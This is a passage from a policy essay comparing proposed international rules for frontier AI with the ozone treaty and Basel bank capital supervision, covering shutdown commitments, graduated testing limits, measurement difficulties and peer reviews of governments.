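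The chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, so a ban on CFCs did not put them out of the refrigerant business. An AI developer that has to withhold its best model has only an older one to offer, and its competitors may be about to release something better. And governments want what frontier models can do, whereas ozone damage was an unwanted side effect of CFCs. Banking is the closer comparison here, because supervisors let banks lend but require a margin of safety and restrict what a bank can do as that margin shrinks. The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to build shutdown mechanisms but did not say when to use them. A graduated rule like the capital buffer could fill that gap by requiring more outside testing as a model approaches a limit, then restricting its release.

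All three comparisons are weakest on rivalry between states. The United States, China and Russia were all in the Basel Committee when it wrote the capital rules, and all three belong to the climate panel and the ozone treaty, so rivals can work together on technical texts. But a weak bank endangers its own country first, and a government gives away no secrets by publishing how many tonnes of CFCs its factories made, whereas a country that discloses how well its models can hack may be revealing a weapon. Governments that see frontier AI as a source of military or economic advantage will also be reluctant to let two thirds of the others tighten limits on it, and Washington and Beijing both seem very unlikely to agree to this at present.

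Article 4 of the ozone treaty puts pressure on countries that stay out by restricting trade with them in the controlled chemicals. A group of governments could similarly refuse to buy AI models, or allow them into their markets, if the developers do not meet a common standard. The threat would be serious from a group that included the United States or the whole EU, but less so from the nine countries behind the Paris Call, because their businesses might lose access to good models.

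### Agreement on what to measure

Ozone negotiators could compare chemicals by multiplying the tonnes of each by its ozone-depleting potential, a number listed in a table. AI evaluators have no comparable calculation, and even government institutes have got different scores for the same model on the same test. This is probably the best scientific reason to doubt that governments could soon write an AI limit as precise as the one on CFCs.

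The older bodies also began with imperfect measurements. The parties to the ozone treaty used an incorrect figure of 0.7 for methyl bromide until they had a better one. They could do this because the treaty included a way to correct it. But an error of that kind makes a chemical look somewhat more harmful than it is, whereas an AI test can miss a dangerous ability altogether.

Finance has a problem much closer to AI's, because many banks use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and a bank that rates its assets as safer needs less capital. The Basel Committee therefore tries to distinguish differences in banks' figures that reflect real risk from those that reflect only their methods. It also wrote a rule, the output floor, that limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement below the result of a standard calculation. About 85 per cent of the committee's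 member jurisdictions now apply the floor.

A similar floor would let an AI developer keep its own evaluations, which may well be better than public ones, but would stop it from treating a model as low-risk if a common test gave a much worse result. Someone would first have to write a common test that is hard to game.

### Grades for governments

The Basel reviews would be the easiest part of these arrangements to copy, and doing so would not require measuring AI. The reviewers examine governments rather than banks, comparing each country's regulations with the common text and publishing a grade with reasons. Reviewers could do the same for the Paris Call by checking whether each of its nine governments has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, recognised a safety standard or given an authority the power to enforce it.

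The EU's experience suggests that expectations for such reviews should be modest. In 2014 the Basel Committee welcomed the European authorities' commitment to move towards the standards, but a bad grade carried no penalty. Reviews also depend on governments supplying information, as Russia's missing entry shows. Still, if European officials claimed that their capital rules were fully in line with the international standard, others could now cite the report to contradict them.
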